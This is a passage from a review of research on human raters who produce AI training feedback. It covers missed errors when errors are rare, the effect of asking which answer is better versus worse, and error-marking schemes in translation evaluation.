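Finding one fault can also make people miss the next. Radiologists who have spotted one abnormality on an image become more likely to overlook a second, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff reported similar failures in 2010 among people with no medical training who searched for two targets at once. Some people keep looking and still miss the second target, even though the name implies that they stop once satisfied.

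Stopping early can by itself cause raters to miss many errors. Suppose an answer contains two errors, and a rater who reads to the end finds each of them 70% of the time. If the rater stops reading 40% of the time after finding the first error, the chance of catching the second drops from 70% to about 50%. A reward model trained on these marks would be trained on more unmarked errors late in an answer, particularly after an obvious mistake.

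The wording of the task can encourage raters to stop looking early. A rater who has to say only whether an answer contains an error can reasonably stop at the first one. A rater comparing two answers may see a glaring error in A and choose B without reading it properly. Raters asked to find every error have no good reason to stop at the first, but they can still get bored, and a developer who pays per answer rewards them for stopping early.

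### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most attempts to eliminate the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before they answered didn't remove the effect, and neither did splitting the display in half or using an eye tracker to show people which areas they hadn't looked at yet. Filming people made them better at finding targets overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

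Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by replacing the fault-finding question with a comparison. They asked which item in a display most resembled the target instead of whether the display contained it. Signal detection theory predicts this result, because choosing the item most like the target requires no criterion. But people also pick an item in every display that has no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, and the effect came back.

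This doesn't show that the rarity of errors has no effect on preference questions, because a rater who compares two answers overall weighs much more than errors. But it suggests that raters could pick the most doubtful claim in every answer, and someone with reference material could then check it. The checker would also see mostly sound claims, so the reference material would have to prevent the kind of misses that a second opinion didn't prevent in Gillies and Kosovicheva's study.

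#### Planting known errors

Becker and colleagues tried planting targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among misshapen Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The researchers then added 50 displays, called probe trials. In one version, every probe contained a T and the probes were scattered through the session. In the other, half the probes contained a T and they all came in one block. After each probe, the students saw whether there was a T and where. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

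The benefit didn't spread to other targets. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained a T, students found more Ts in the ordinary displays but no more Os, and the same held in reverse. When the probes mixed the two letters, detection of a letter tended to improve the more often it appeared in them. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, probes raised the overall hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, mostly because students were less likely to overlook the target entirely. They were no better at recognising a target once they looked at it. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes, which helps explain why the benefit was limited to that letter.

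In a fourth experiment, probes raised the hit rate for the commonly planted letter with or without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that probes help mainly by making that letter seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because students who miss a planted target would otherwise never learn it was there.

Planting false dates would probably help raters catch false dates but do little to help them catch unsupported conclusions or omissions. A developer would need a varied set of planted errors and would have to update it as the model's mistakes changed. The experiments also used displays in which hardly anyone made a false alarm, so Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity properly. Sound sentences are often much easier to mistake for faulty ones than an L is for a T.

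In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) used a harder task to compare planted targets, which they call catch trials, with the double screening used for mammograms in the Australian state of Victoria. In double screening, two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. With catch trials, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The workload was the same, but the share of images with a target rose from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the results.

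When the targets were blurred discs that looked somewhat like tumours, people found more of them under the catch-trial system. They also made almost three times as many false alarms, and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, was no better. Chen and Howe concluded that the system did not warrant a clinical trial. The study had only seven pairs of initial readers, mostly students, so the comparison is rough, but the result matches what usually happens when people lower their criterion. A developer who cares mainly about missed errors might accept the additional false alarms, provided that somebody checks the extra marks.

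#### Adding a second reader

Double reading also has a mixed record, and reviewers disagree about whether Wolfe's test of it succeeded. Kunar and colleagues count it as a success, while Becker and colleagues and Chen and Howe count it as a failure. The benefit of a second reader depends largely on whether the two readers miss the same errors. If each independently misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%, but if they miss the same ones, the second reader adds nothing. Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

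*Errors in visual search* offers a possible explanation. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so another look could catch many of them, but they missed faint targets more consistently. A misspelling in an answer is like a clearly visible target, so a second rater will often catch it if the first one doesn't. A plausible false date is more like a faint target, and a second rater helps very little if neither rater knows when Meighen left office.

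#### Changing what people believe

Kunar and colleagues had 60 participants without medical training look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. A third of the participants got no feedback, and the rest were given false figures. Half of those given figures were told they were missing about 16.5% of cancers, slightly better than the 20% that most people supposedly missed. The other half were told they were doing badly, missing about 40%.

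People in the last group missed fewer cancers than those without feedback, but they also made more false alarms. Their criterion fell, and their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Flattering feedback made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but misses didn't fall and false alarms rose. In another experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

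A guideline that tells raters they are overlooking too many errors could have the same effect. A developer would need to plant correct sentences as well as faulty ones to find out whether the raters had improved.

#### Choosing better inspectors

If people are hard to change, a developer could look for those who are already good at the job. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tested 141 students and found that five measures, including visual memory and performance when targets were common, together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. But Ann Speed, a contributor to the paper by See and colleagues, reports that her team studied more than 1,000 baggage screeners at ten US airports and never found a test or group of tests that explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.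 Speed's figure is the safer guide because the screeners were doing something much closer to their real job. For raters, a trial on answers with known errors is likely to be more useful than a general aptitude test.

### From images to text

All the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled come from visual search, which differs from rating an answer in at least one important way. Someone who looks straight at a weapon in a traveller's bag will usually recognise it, but a reader can look straight at a false claim, know the truth and still accept it. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's, because the wrong name fits the story well enough to go unnoticed. Someone who knows that Meighen lost office in 1921 could miss the error in "until 1926" in the same way, and more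 time or a list of prime ministers would not necessarily help.

Some of the visual results have counterparts in reading. Thomson and colleagues found that the criterion rose over time in a task with words, and Levari and colleagues found that people's idea of an unethical proposal widened in a task with written descriptions. Both tasks were simpler than checking an answer, because people judged one word or one proposal at a time and did not have to find the fault in a longer text.

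Software inspection is closer to error marking. Reviewers read a program or its specification and list the defects, often without running anything. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspections work, but much less certainty about whether they are cost-effective. Developers of language models face the same uncertainty about error marking, which can take several minutes per answer.

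In another experiment published the same year, Porter, Votta and Victor Basili compared ways of reading software requirements documents to find faults. Forty-eight computer science students took part. Some read however they liked, some used a checklist of fault types, and some followed a scenario, a set of detailed steps for finding one class of fault. Students with a checklist found no more faults than those who read freely. Students with a scenario found more, and the extra faults were of the class they were looking for.

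That agrees with Becker and colleagues' finding that people search best for what they have in mind. It differs in that students who followed a scenario were no worse than the others at finding faults outside it, which is encouraging. The checklist result is more of a problem for fault-finding questions, because an instruction like Wu and colleagues' is close to a checklist. It lists the types of error to highlight but not how to find them. With a scenario for answer A, the rater would list every date, look each one up and only then decide what to mark.

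## Why asking which answer is worse is not the reverse of asking which is better

An instruction like the one from Wu and colleagues differs from a preference question in several ways at once. The smallest change to a preference question keeps the same two answers and the single click, but asks which answer is worse instead of which is better. In theory, a developer could collect either label and reverse it to get the other, because the Bradley–Terry rule implies that a rater who picks A as better 70% of the time would pick A as worse 30% of the time.

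Treating "which answer is worse?" as the reverse of "which answer is better?" assumes that people's preferences don't depend on how someone asks for them. Psychologists call this assumption procedural invariance. They have tested it by having some people choose one of two options and others reject one.

### Merits when choosing, faults when rejecting

In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir proposed the compatibility hypothesis, that people give more weight to merits when choosing, because they are looking for reasons to pick something, and to faults when rejecting, because they are looking for reasons to drop something. To test this, he paired a rich option, which had strong merits and strong faults, with a bland one that had neither.

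*Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) describes one of the original problems, in which participants imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. One parent had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems and led an extremely active social life. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked the second parent. When he asked other participants which parent should be denied custody, 55% picked the same one.

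Those two shares add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the questions were mirror images. Shafir ran eight such problems, on topics including holidays, lotteries and ice cream. The rich option's total was between 110% and 125% in all of them, according to figures collected in *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021).

Answers A and B about Canada fit this pattern. A is rich, with five true claims and a wrong date, while B is bland, with two true claims and no false ones. Suppose a rater notices the wrong date and thinks it matters as much as three true claims. A then has three more units of merit than B and three more units of fault. Let merits have a weight of 0.6 and faults 0.4 when the rater looks for the better answer, and swap the weights when the rater looks for the worse one:

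A's lead when choosing = 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6

A's lead when rejecting = 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6

Under the logistic function, this rater picks A 65% of the time whether asked which answer is better or which is worse. A reward model would score A 0.6 above B if trained on the "better" labels, 0.6 below B if trained on flipped "worse" labels, and the same as B if trained on an equal mix of the two.

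The reversal happens only if merits and faults nearly cancel out. With these weights, A's extra merits must count for between two thirds and one and a half times as much as its extra faults. If the rater thinks the date matters only as much as one true claim, A wins under both questions. The rater then picks A as better 80% of the time and as worse 35% of the time, for a total of 115%, which is still well over 100%.

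If the rater doesn't notice the wrong date, A seems to have four more true claims than B and no faults, and the rater picks A as worse only 17% of the time. Changing the weights affects only the faults that the rater has found.

Asking for the worse answer might also make raters search harder for faults. Shafir's custody problem can't show whether it does, because participants read a short list of attributes and didn't have to look for faults. Research of this kind tests how people weigh faults they can plainly see, but raters also have to find the faults.

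### A bigger gap when choosing

In 1995 Yoav Ganzach reported the opposite pattern, with people favouring the rich option more when rejecting than when choosing. Two years later, Wedell suggested that the overall attractiveness of the rich options could explain both results. Shafir's had generally been more attractive than the alternatives, while Ganzach's had been less attractive.

According to Wedell's accentuation hypothesis, people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between options when choosing. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024), in *Framing the Default*, contrast this with compatibility, in which the question directs attention to either merits or faults. Under accentuation, people consider both merits and faults whichever question they get.

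Suppose the lead counts for twice as much when people choose:

| Rich option's lead when rejecting | Pick it as better | Pick it as worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (more attractive) | 88% | 27% | 115% |
| 0 (equally attractive) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| −1 (less attractive) | 12% | 73% | 85% |

The total depends on how attractive the options are, not on how rich they are. People also favor the same option under both questions, so a reward model trained on "worse" labels would rank the answers in the same order, with smaller gaps between them. For a developer, this would be a much milder problem than the reversal that compatibility allows.

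The same pattern could also arise if rejecting is harder than choosing. Chen and Proctor argued in 2017 that rejecting leaves people with less attention for comparing the options, which makes their answers noisier. Ganzach (2025) gives an example in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*. If 70% of people choose an option, 30% would reject it in the absence of noise. If noise moves that share 5 points closer to an even split, 35% reject it, and the shares choosing and rejecting it add up to 105% instead of 100%.

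Misreading the question would have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, and one in ten of those asked for the worse answer clicks on the one they think is better out of habit. The share who pick the preferred answer as worse rises from 20% to 26%. Shafir and Cheek also think that response errors contribute significantly to the difference between choosing and rejecting. A developer could reduce such errors with a clearer button or a confirmation step, but these would not address a real change in how raters weigh merits and faults.

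### Attempts to repeat the finding

Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 published studies, gave Shafir's custody problem to thousands of people. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a database of replications, quotes the project's 2018 report as finding a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir objected that the project used only one of his eight problems and did not vary the order of the parents. He also suspected that some attributes had changed meaning since the original study.

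Chandrashekar and colleagues then gave all eight problems to 1,026 people online. They measured, in standard deviations, how much more people favoured the rich option when choosing than when rejecting. The original studies had averaged 0.38. The new average was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), so there was no overall effect. The table shows the results for individual problems, which are more informative. It leaves out the eighth, which had three lotteries and a two-step rejection.

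| Problem | Rich option's total, 1993 | Picked it as better, 2021 | Picked it as worse, 2021 | Total, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| Holiday | 115% | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8% |
| University course | 110% | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1% |
| Lottery, first version | 125% | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0% |
| Lottery, second version | 117% | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3% |
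| Election | 113% | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2% |

When the options were about equally popular, the totals were close to 100%. They were well above 100% for the rich lotteries, which were popular, and well below 100% for the rich election candidate, who was unpopular. Accentuation predicts this pattern, and an exploratory statistical analysis supported it. So did a second analysis using each person's own ratings of the options, although people gave those ratings after deciding, so the decision may have influenced the ratings.

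Shafir and Cheek replied that the old attributes no longer suited the test. They asked two groups of about 170 people to rate parental attributes from −5 to 5, and the raters saw the supposedly neutral parent as quite good. Average working hours, for instance, scored nearly 2 in one rating. Shafir and Cheek then rebuilt the custody problem with attributes that people currently saw as neutral, clearly good or clearly bad. Among 552 participants, 71% of those asked to award custody chose the rich parent, as did 57% of those asked to deny it. In a second version with 564 people, which kept the original rich parent and changed the neutral one, the two percentages added up to 119%.

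In a comment written later in 2024, Ganzach favors accentuation but allows that both processes could operate at once. He argues that Shafir's problems can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because the rich option was always the more attractive one and both therefore predict a total above 100%. He calls for a preregistered experiment in which the bland option is more attractive. He also suggests that online workers may have put less effort into the harder task of rejecting than Shafir's Princeton students did, which would strengthen accentuation.

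In *On the process and value of direct close replications*, Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) answered Shafir and Cheek by pointing out that the successful versions covered one problem out of eight, and that Shafir and Cheek had not preregistered how they would select the attributes. No one can check how much the attributes have changed, because the 1993 ratings no longer exist. Chandrashekar and Feldman also worried that the theory could not be refuted if its supporters could blame every failure on a change in context.

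Both sides have a point, but Ganzach leaves out some evidence from Shafir's election problem, which did have an unattractive rich option. In 1993, 21% of participants voted for that candidate and 92% voted against, a total of 113%. Accentuation predicts a total below 100%, so this result favours compatibility, though the same problem produced a total of only 80% in 2021.

The rebuilt custody problem is also stronger evidence than its total of 128% suggests, because most people picked the rich parent under both questions. Accentuation or noise can shrink a majority but shouldn't turn it into a minority. If the participants were split evenly between the questions, the smaller majority, 57%, is a little over two standard errors above half, so the reversal is probably real but not certain. It also comes from a single problem, which the original author rebuilt to show the effect.

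Shafir's broad claim, that people tend to both choose and reject options with more pronounced merits and faults more often, has not held up across his own problems. There is better support for the claim that the gap between options is smaller when people reject than when they choose. A true reversal seems possible when one option has large merits and large faults that almost cancel out. Raters could well see such pairs, since they often compare a detailed answer that contains an error with a safe answer that says little.

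The wording can matter even when neither option has both unusually good and unusually bad features. Chandrashekar and Fillon asked 1,072 people to choose or reject one of two jobs, one with higher pay and the other with more holiday, and then one of two medicines. They report a strong effect of the wording in both cases.

The wording of the question can also affect how sure people feel. *Rejecting a bad option feels like choosing a good one* found, across several experiments with 4,151 people in total, that people were more confident when the question matched the options, as when they were asked to reject one of two bad things. If raters behave the same way, those comparing two poor answers might click "slightly better" when asked for the better one, but "clearly worse" when asked for the worse one. A developer who uses these degrees of preference in training would then get a different reward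 gap from the same opinion.

### Rewording the question in feedback for AI

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that varied only the question participants were asked. Participants learned to steer a delivery vehicle around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. One path might earn more points in the stretch shown, while the other made better progress towards the goal.

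The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards the path that had earned more points so far (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved choices slightly towards the better-planned path, but not significantly. This may be partly because the control groups already tended to judge paths that way.

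The researchers also trained reward models on the choices. Both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question, provided the training method assumed the kind of judgement the question was meant to encourage. So even a small change in the labels may affect the trained system.

A follow-up with ten people per question added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers hoped that one question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", would make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points earned. It had no significant effect on this, but it did significantly shift choices towards the path with better decisions. Developers can't assume that rewording a question will have the intended effect, although with so few people and several comparisons, this result could be chance.

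These questions all asked which path was better in some respect, and none asked which was worse. The paths also differed from text because participants knew exactly how many points everything was worth, whereas a rater often doesn't know whether a claim is true. The study also notes that most language-model training treats an answer as a single step, which removes the difference between the kinds of judgement the study tested.

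The closest attempt to test this with text is a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues. Fifteen people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100 under different wordings of the question, such as "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" Both questions are about approval, so the survey doesn't compare asking about merits with asking about faults.

Ghafouri and colleagues report in most detail on two pairs of prompts that participants scored for harm. The prompts in each pair made the same request in different words, so the rewording was in the material being scored rather than in the question participants answered. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one of them (p = 0.025). Yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the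 average shift, which would normally require many more people to change their scores substantially.

A survey this small can suggest that wording is worth testing, but it can't show the size or direction of the effect. It also needed a comparison group that scored the same wording twice. In a public dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. With raters that inconsistent, some scores will change after any rewording, even if the new wording itself has no effect.

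Neither study compares asking which answer is better with asking which is worse for answers from a language model. Developers have collected data in which raters picked the more harmful of two answers, but those labels alone can't show which answer the same raters would have picked if asked for the less harmful one.

A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to two randomly assigned groups, asking one for the better answer and the other for the worse. Each pair would contain a detailed, flawed answer and a bland one, with most raters preferring the detailed answer in some pairs and the bland one in others. When the detailed answer is the less popular one, compatibility predicts that the percentage of raters choosing it as better and the percentage choosing it as worse will add up to more than 100%, while accentuation predicts a total below 100%. If each rater judged only one pair,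 reliably telling a 50% preference from a 60% one would require nearly 400 raters for each question.

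## What raters catch and miss under each question

The closest substitutes for that test are studies in which people judged the same outputs in more than one way. None of them changes only the wording of the question. The raters also differ in expertise, how many texts they see at once and how long they spend, and these differences often matter more than the question does.

### Scoring answers and checking them for errors

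Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 900 texts that summarised news, described products or explained how to do something. Language models from 2023 wrote most of them. One group scored each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance, bad formatting, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, self-contradiction, refusing a reasonable request, and overstepping what a chatbot can do.

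The researchers then estimated how much each reported error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the researchers could conclude little about them.

People who give overall scores may fail to notice false claims rather than forgive them. A second experiment suggests that even people looking for errors miss most of them. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new texts, using hidden instructions to make some sound assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

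| Style of text | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

If the researchers' rates are right, the crowdworkers found at most about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary texts, even if they raised no false alarms. They found at most 9% in assertive texts and at most 57% in cautious ones. The instructions had asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

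The crowdworkers also got the order wrong, reporting the most factual errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. A reward model trained on these reports would learn to penalise caution, which would count against answer C. The totals don't show which reports were correct, so we can't tell whether the crowdworkers spotted more real errors in the cautious texts or mistook doubt for error.

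The researchers divided the 300 texts among five styles (the other two used simple and complex language), so each of their own rates is based on only about 60 texts. With so few texts, the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on ordinary texts is too large to be explained by chance.

These misses cast some doubt on the small effect estimated for factual errors in the first experiment. Suppose 20.3% of texts contain a factual error, and the error-checkers report one in 4.3% of texts, with a third of those reports being false alarms. Then 67% of the reported texts contain an error, but so do 18% of the others. Comparing the two groups' quality scores would show only about half of an error's true effect. Refusals are easy to spot, so their estimated effect would shrink much less. Refusal may still matter more to people than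 a false claim, but probably not by as much as the estimates suggest.

Raters who were asked to report specific kinds of error were also influenced by their general opinion of the text. As an attention check, the researchers included some texts that answered a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves, yet these raters reported more factual errors and contradictions in them.

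Tone may also affect overall scores. A third group rated how assertive each text was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good texts may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

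#### Does looking for errors change the verdict?

The error-checkers gave each text an overall score after reporting its errors. For almost every kind of error, these scores followed their error reports more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues concluded that the checklist had primed the error-checkers to give the listed errors more weight in their scores. The average score hardly changed, and in the first experiment the two groups' averages differed by at most 0.13 points for any source of texts.

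Some of that closer match would appear even without priming, because the same person made both judgements. A rater who wrongly believes a date is false will report an error and also lower the score, while another rater's score won't reflect that mistake. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with error reports from a third group.

All this evidence comes from 2023 models and from raters who were either crowdworkers or the researchers themselves, acting as experts. Current models make fewer and subtler errors, which probably makes checking harder, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

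### A rater can report few errors and still choose well

People do better than these figures suggest when they compare two answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long answers from the same model and planted one to three factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one answer of each pair. Three people then said which answer they preferred. They called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the answer without the planted errors in 76.83% of the rest.

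One rater could produce both this result and the crowdworkers' low error count, so a low count doesn't prove that people can't tell true from false. A rater with a d′ of 1 and a high criterion of about 1.6 would report an error in about 14% of faulty texts and 2% of sound ones. If 20.3% of texts are faulty, that comes to about 4% of all texts, close to the crowdworkers' figure. Yet the same rater would pick the sound text over a faulty one 76% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the raters and texts in the two studies were different.

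The planted-error pairs made it unusually easy to favour the accurate answer, because the two answers had similar style and quality. In real pairs, other differences also affect the choice. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices by researchers between AI-written answers to scientific questions. The researchers were slightly more likely to choose an answer that cited a wider range of sources, and slightly less likely to choose one with more citations in total. A typical difference in the number of citations (one standard deviation) changed an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points.

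In a smaller set of 169 choices, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a visible fault that they needed no specialist knowledge to catch. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, although they had access to them, so we can't tell from their analysis how often an expert chose an answer with a false claim.

Developers can also ask about particular faults by having raters choose between two answers. *REPA* (2025) had three native speakers compare pairs of Russian answers on each of ten error types, for instance by asking which answer had fewer repetitions, and then say which answer was better overall. Raters could choose either answer or say that both were good or both were bad, which restores some of the information that a plain comparison loses. At least two of the three agreed in 95% or more of cases, but this is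 a lenient measure, because three people choosing at random among the four options would reach 62.5%.

### When scores and choices disagree

Much of the disagreement between people's scores and choices in Bansal and colleagues' study seems to be ordinary disagreement between people, though the researchers treated the 41% agreement as a problem with the methods. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same answer about 66% of the time. The researchers also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between scores and choices is 63.1%.

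Raters who chose the better answer apparently agreed with each other no more than choices agreed with scores. This is a rough comparison, because the first agreement is between one person and a majority, and the second is between two methods.

The evaluation method did seem to affect which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People compared the selected answers with another model's. When they judged by choosing, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the starting model, and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they judged by scoring, the gains were about 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one. A developer who evaluates a model with the same question used in training may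 therefore overestimate the benefit.

### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have the most experience asking raters to mark errors. They can check each translation against the original text, they can hire professionals, and an annual evaluation called WMT gives them many competing translations of the same material. Their most detailed scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters highlight each error and record its type and severity.

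In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues set out the version of error marking that WMT researchers adopted. Its main error types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to mark. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and a segment with no errors scores zero.

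A similar scheme for answers could favour C. A would lose 5 points if its wrong date counted as a major error. B would lose 10 if each of its two missing names counted as a major omission, and C would lose none if the guideline accepted hedged claims. But that result depends on the weights and on raters noticing the errors. Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. They didn't try to measure how much the errors would harm a reader.

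They used the scheme to compare the effect of raters' expertise with the effect of the question's form. Professional translators marked errors in news translations from WMT 2020, while a different group of professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6. Crowdworkers also used the 0-to-6 scale. Each language pair had ten sources of translations, including two or three human ones. The table gives the ranks of the sources whose positions changed most.

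| Translation | Crowdworkers, scores | Professionals, scores | Professionals, error marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German: human paraphrase | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German: Tencent | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Chinese to English: second human translation | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English: THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Chinese to English: DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Almost all the change in the rankings comes from replacing crowdworkers with professionals. When professionals marked errors instead of giving scores, only two neighbouring German systems swapped places, and the Chinese ranking stayed the same apart from a tie. WMT's original ratings ranked both human translations in the table last. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, and so rate free but correct paraphrases too low.

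Professionals rated each segment three times and crowdworkers only once, so part of the crowdworkers' odd ranking may be noise. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten Chinese sources all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, which makes it hard to separate good translations from bad.

The question mattered more for individual segments. The professionals' scores and error marks had a rank correlation of about 0.5, so the two methods ordered roughly three out of four pairs of segments the same way. A reward model learns from individual judgements, so this figure is more relevant to training than the nearly identical system rankings. But some of the disagreement must come from using different raters. Among professionals marking Chinese-to-English errors, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although each had a similar mix of work.

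### Marking one text or two

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professionals judge each translation in three ways, to keep differences between people from affecting the comparison. The professionals marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and chose the better of two without marking anything. Three people judged every translation, and the researchers measured how well the three agreed on which one was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

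| Languages | Single-text marking | Paired marking | Paired choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Raters had low agreement under every method. They agreed only slightly more when choosing the better text than when marking errors in one text at a time, and they agreed most when marking errors in two texts together, especially in German. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while raters who only choose have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else in their heads.

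Raters marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When both translations contained the same faulty wording, raters who saw them one at a time marked it in both only 27% of the time in Chinese-to-English and 45% in English-to-German. Side by side, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. Inconsistent marks matter because they would train a reward model on the same words labelled as wrong in one place and acceptable in another.

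Consistency also improved between translations that raters had not seen together, to 47% and 64%. Seeing pairs may have given raters a more stable idea of what counts as an error. But they marked single texts in 2023 and pairs in 2024, so some of the improvement could come from practice or a change in habits.

In Chinese-to-English translations, raters also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw pairs. Part of the increase came from raters moving some style or terminology errors into the accuracy category. But the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system and found that many of the accuracy errors were new. An error is easier to notice when it appears in only one of two translations. They found no such increase in English-to-German.

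Song and colleagues estimate that paired choice cost about a third less than single-text marking, and it ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Its main weakness was that raters called 16% to 19% of segments ties, compared with about 7% under single-text marking. Some of those ties are probably more accurate than the small differences that single-text marking produces, because a rater who misses an error in one translation makes it look better than an equally flawed one.

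Paired choice may work less well for long answers. Agreement was 0.31 for the shortest third of the German segments and 0.16 for the longest third, which averaged about 129 English words. Many chatbot answers are much longer.

#### More texts on the screen, fewer marks

Pairing doesn't always make people find more errors. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations, seeing one to four translations at a time. The average time per translated segment fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation on the screen to 53.7 seconds with three, partly because raters didn't need to reread the original. Different raters' scores also moved closer together.

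However, the number of marks fell from 1.9 to 1.5 per segment, and scores rose for all ten sources of translations, by an average of 4 points out of 100. Raters may have missed more errors, raised fewer false alarms or become more tolerant after seeing how hard the passage was to translate. We can't tell which without a separate check of the marks.

AI judges show a similar pattern. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had three AI models mark translation errors and compared their marks with human ones. Showing the models two translations at once helped them rank translations but not locate errors. For example, the share of errors that Gemini 3 Flash found fell from 38.9% to 32.5% when it saw pairs, while the share of its marks that were right rose from 49.1% to 53.7%. A higher criterion for marking errors would produce this pattern. People may not behave like AI judges, but both results suggest that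 a developer shouldn't assume pairing will reveal more faults.

Side-by-side marking is nevertheless becoming more common. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes software for this kind of work, lists the forthcoming WMT 2026 report under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

### The same task in different hands

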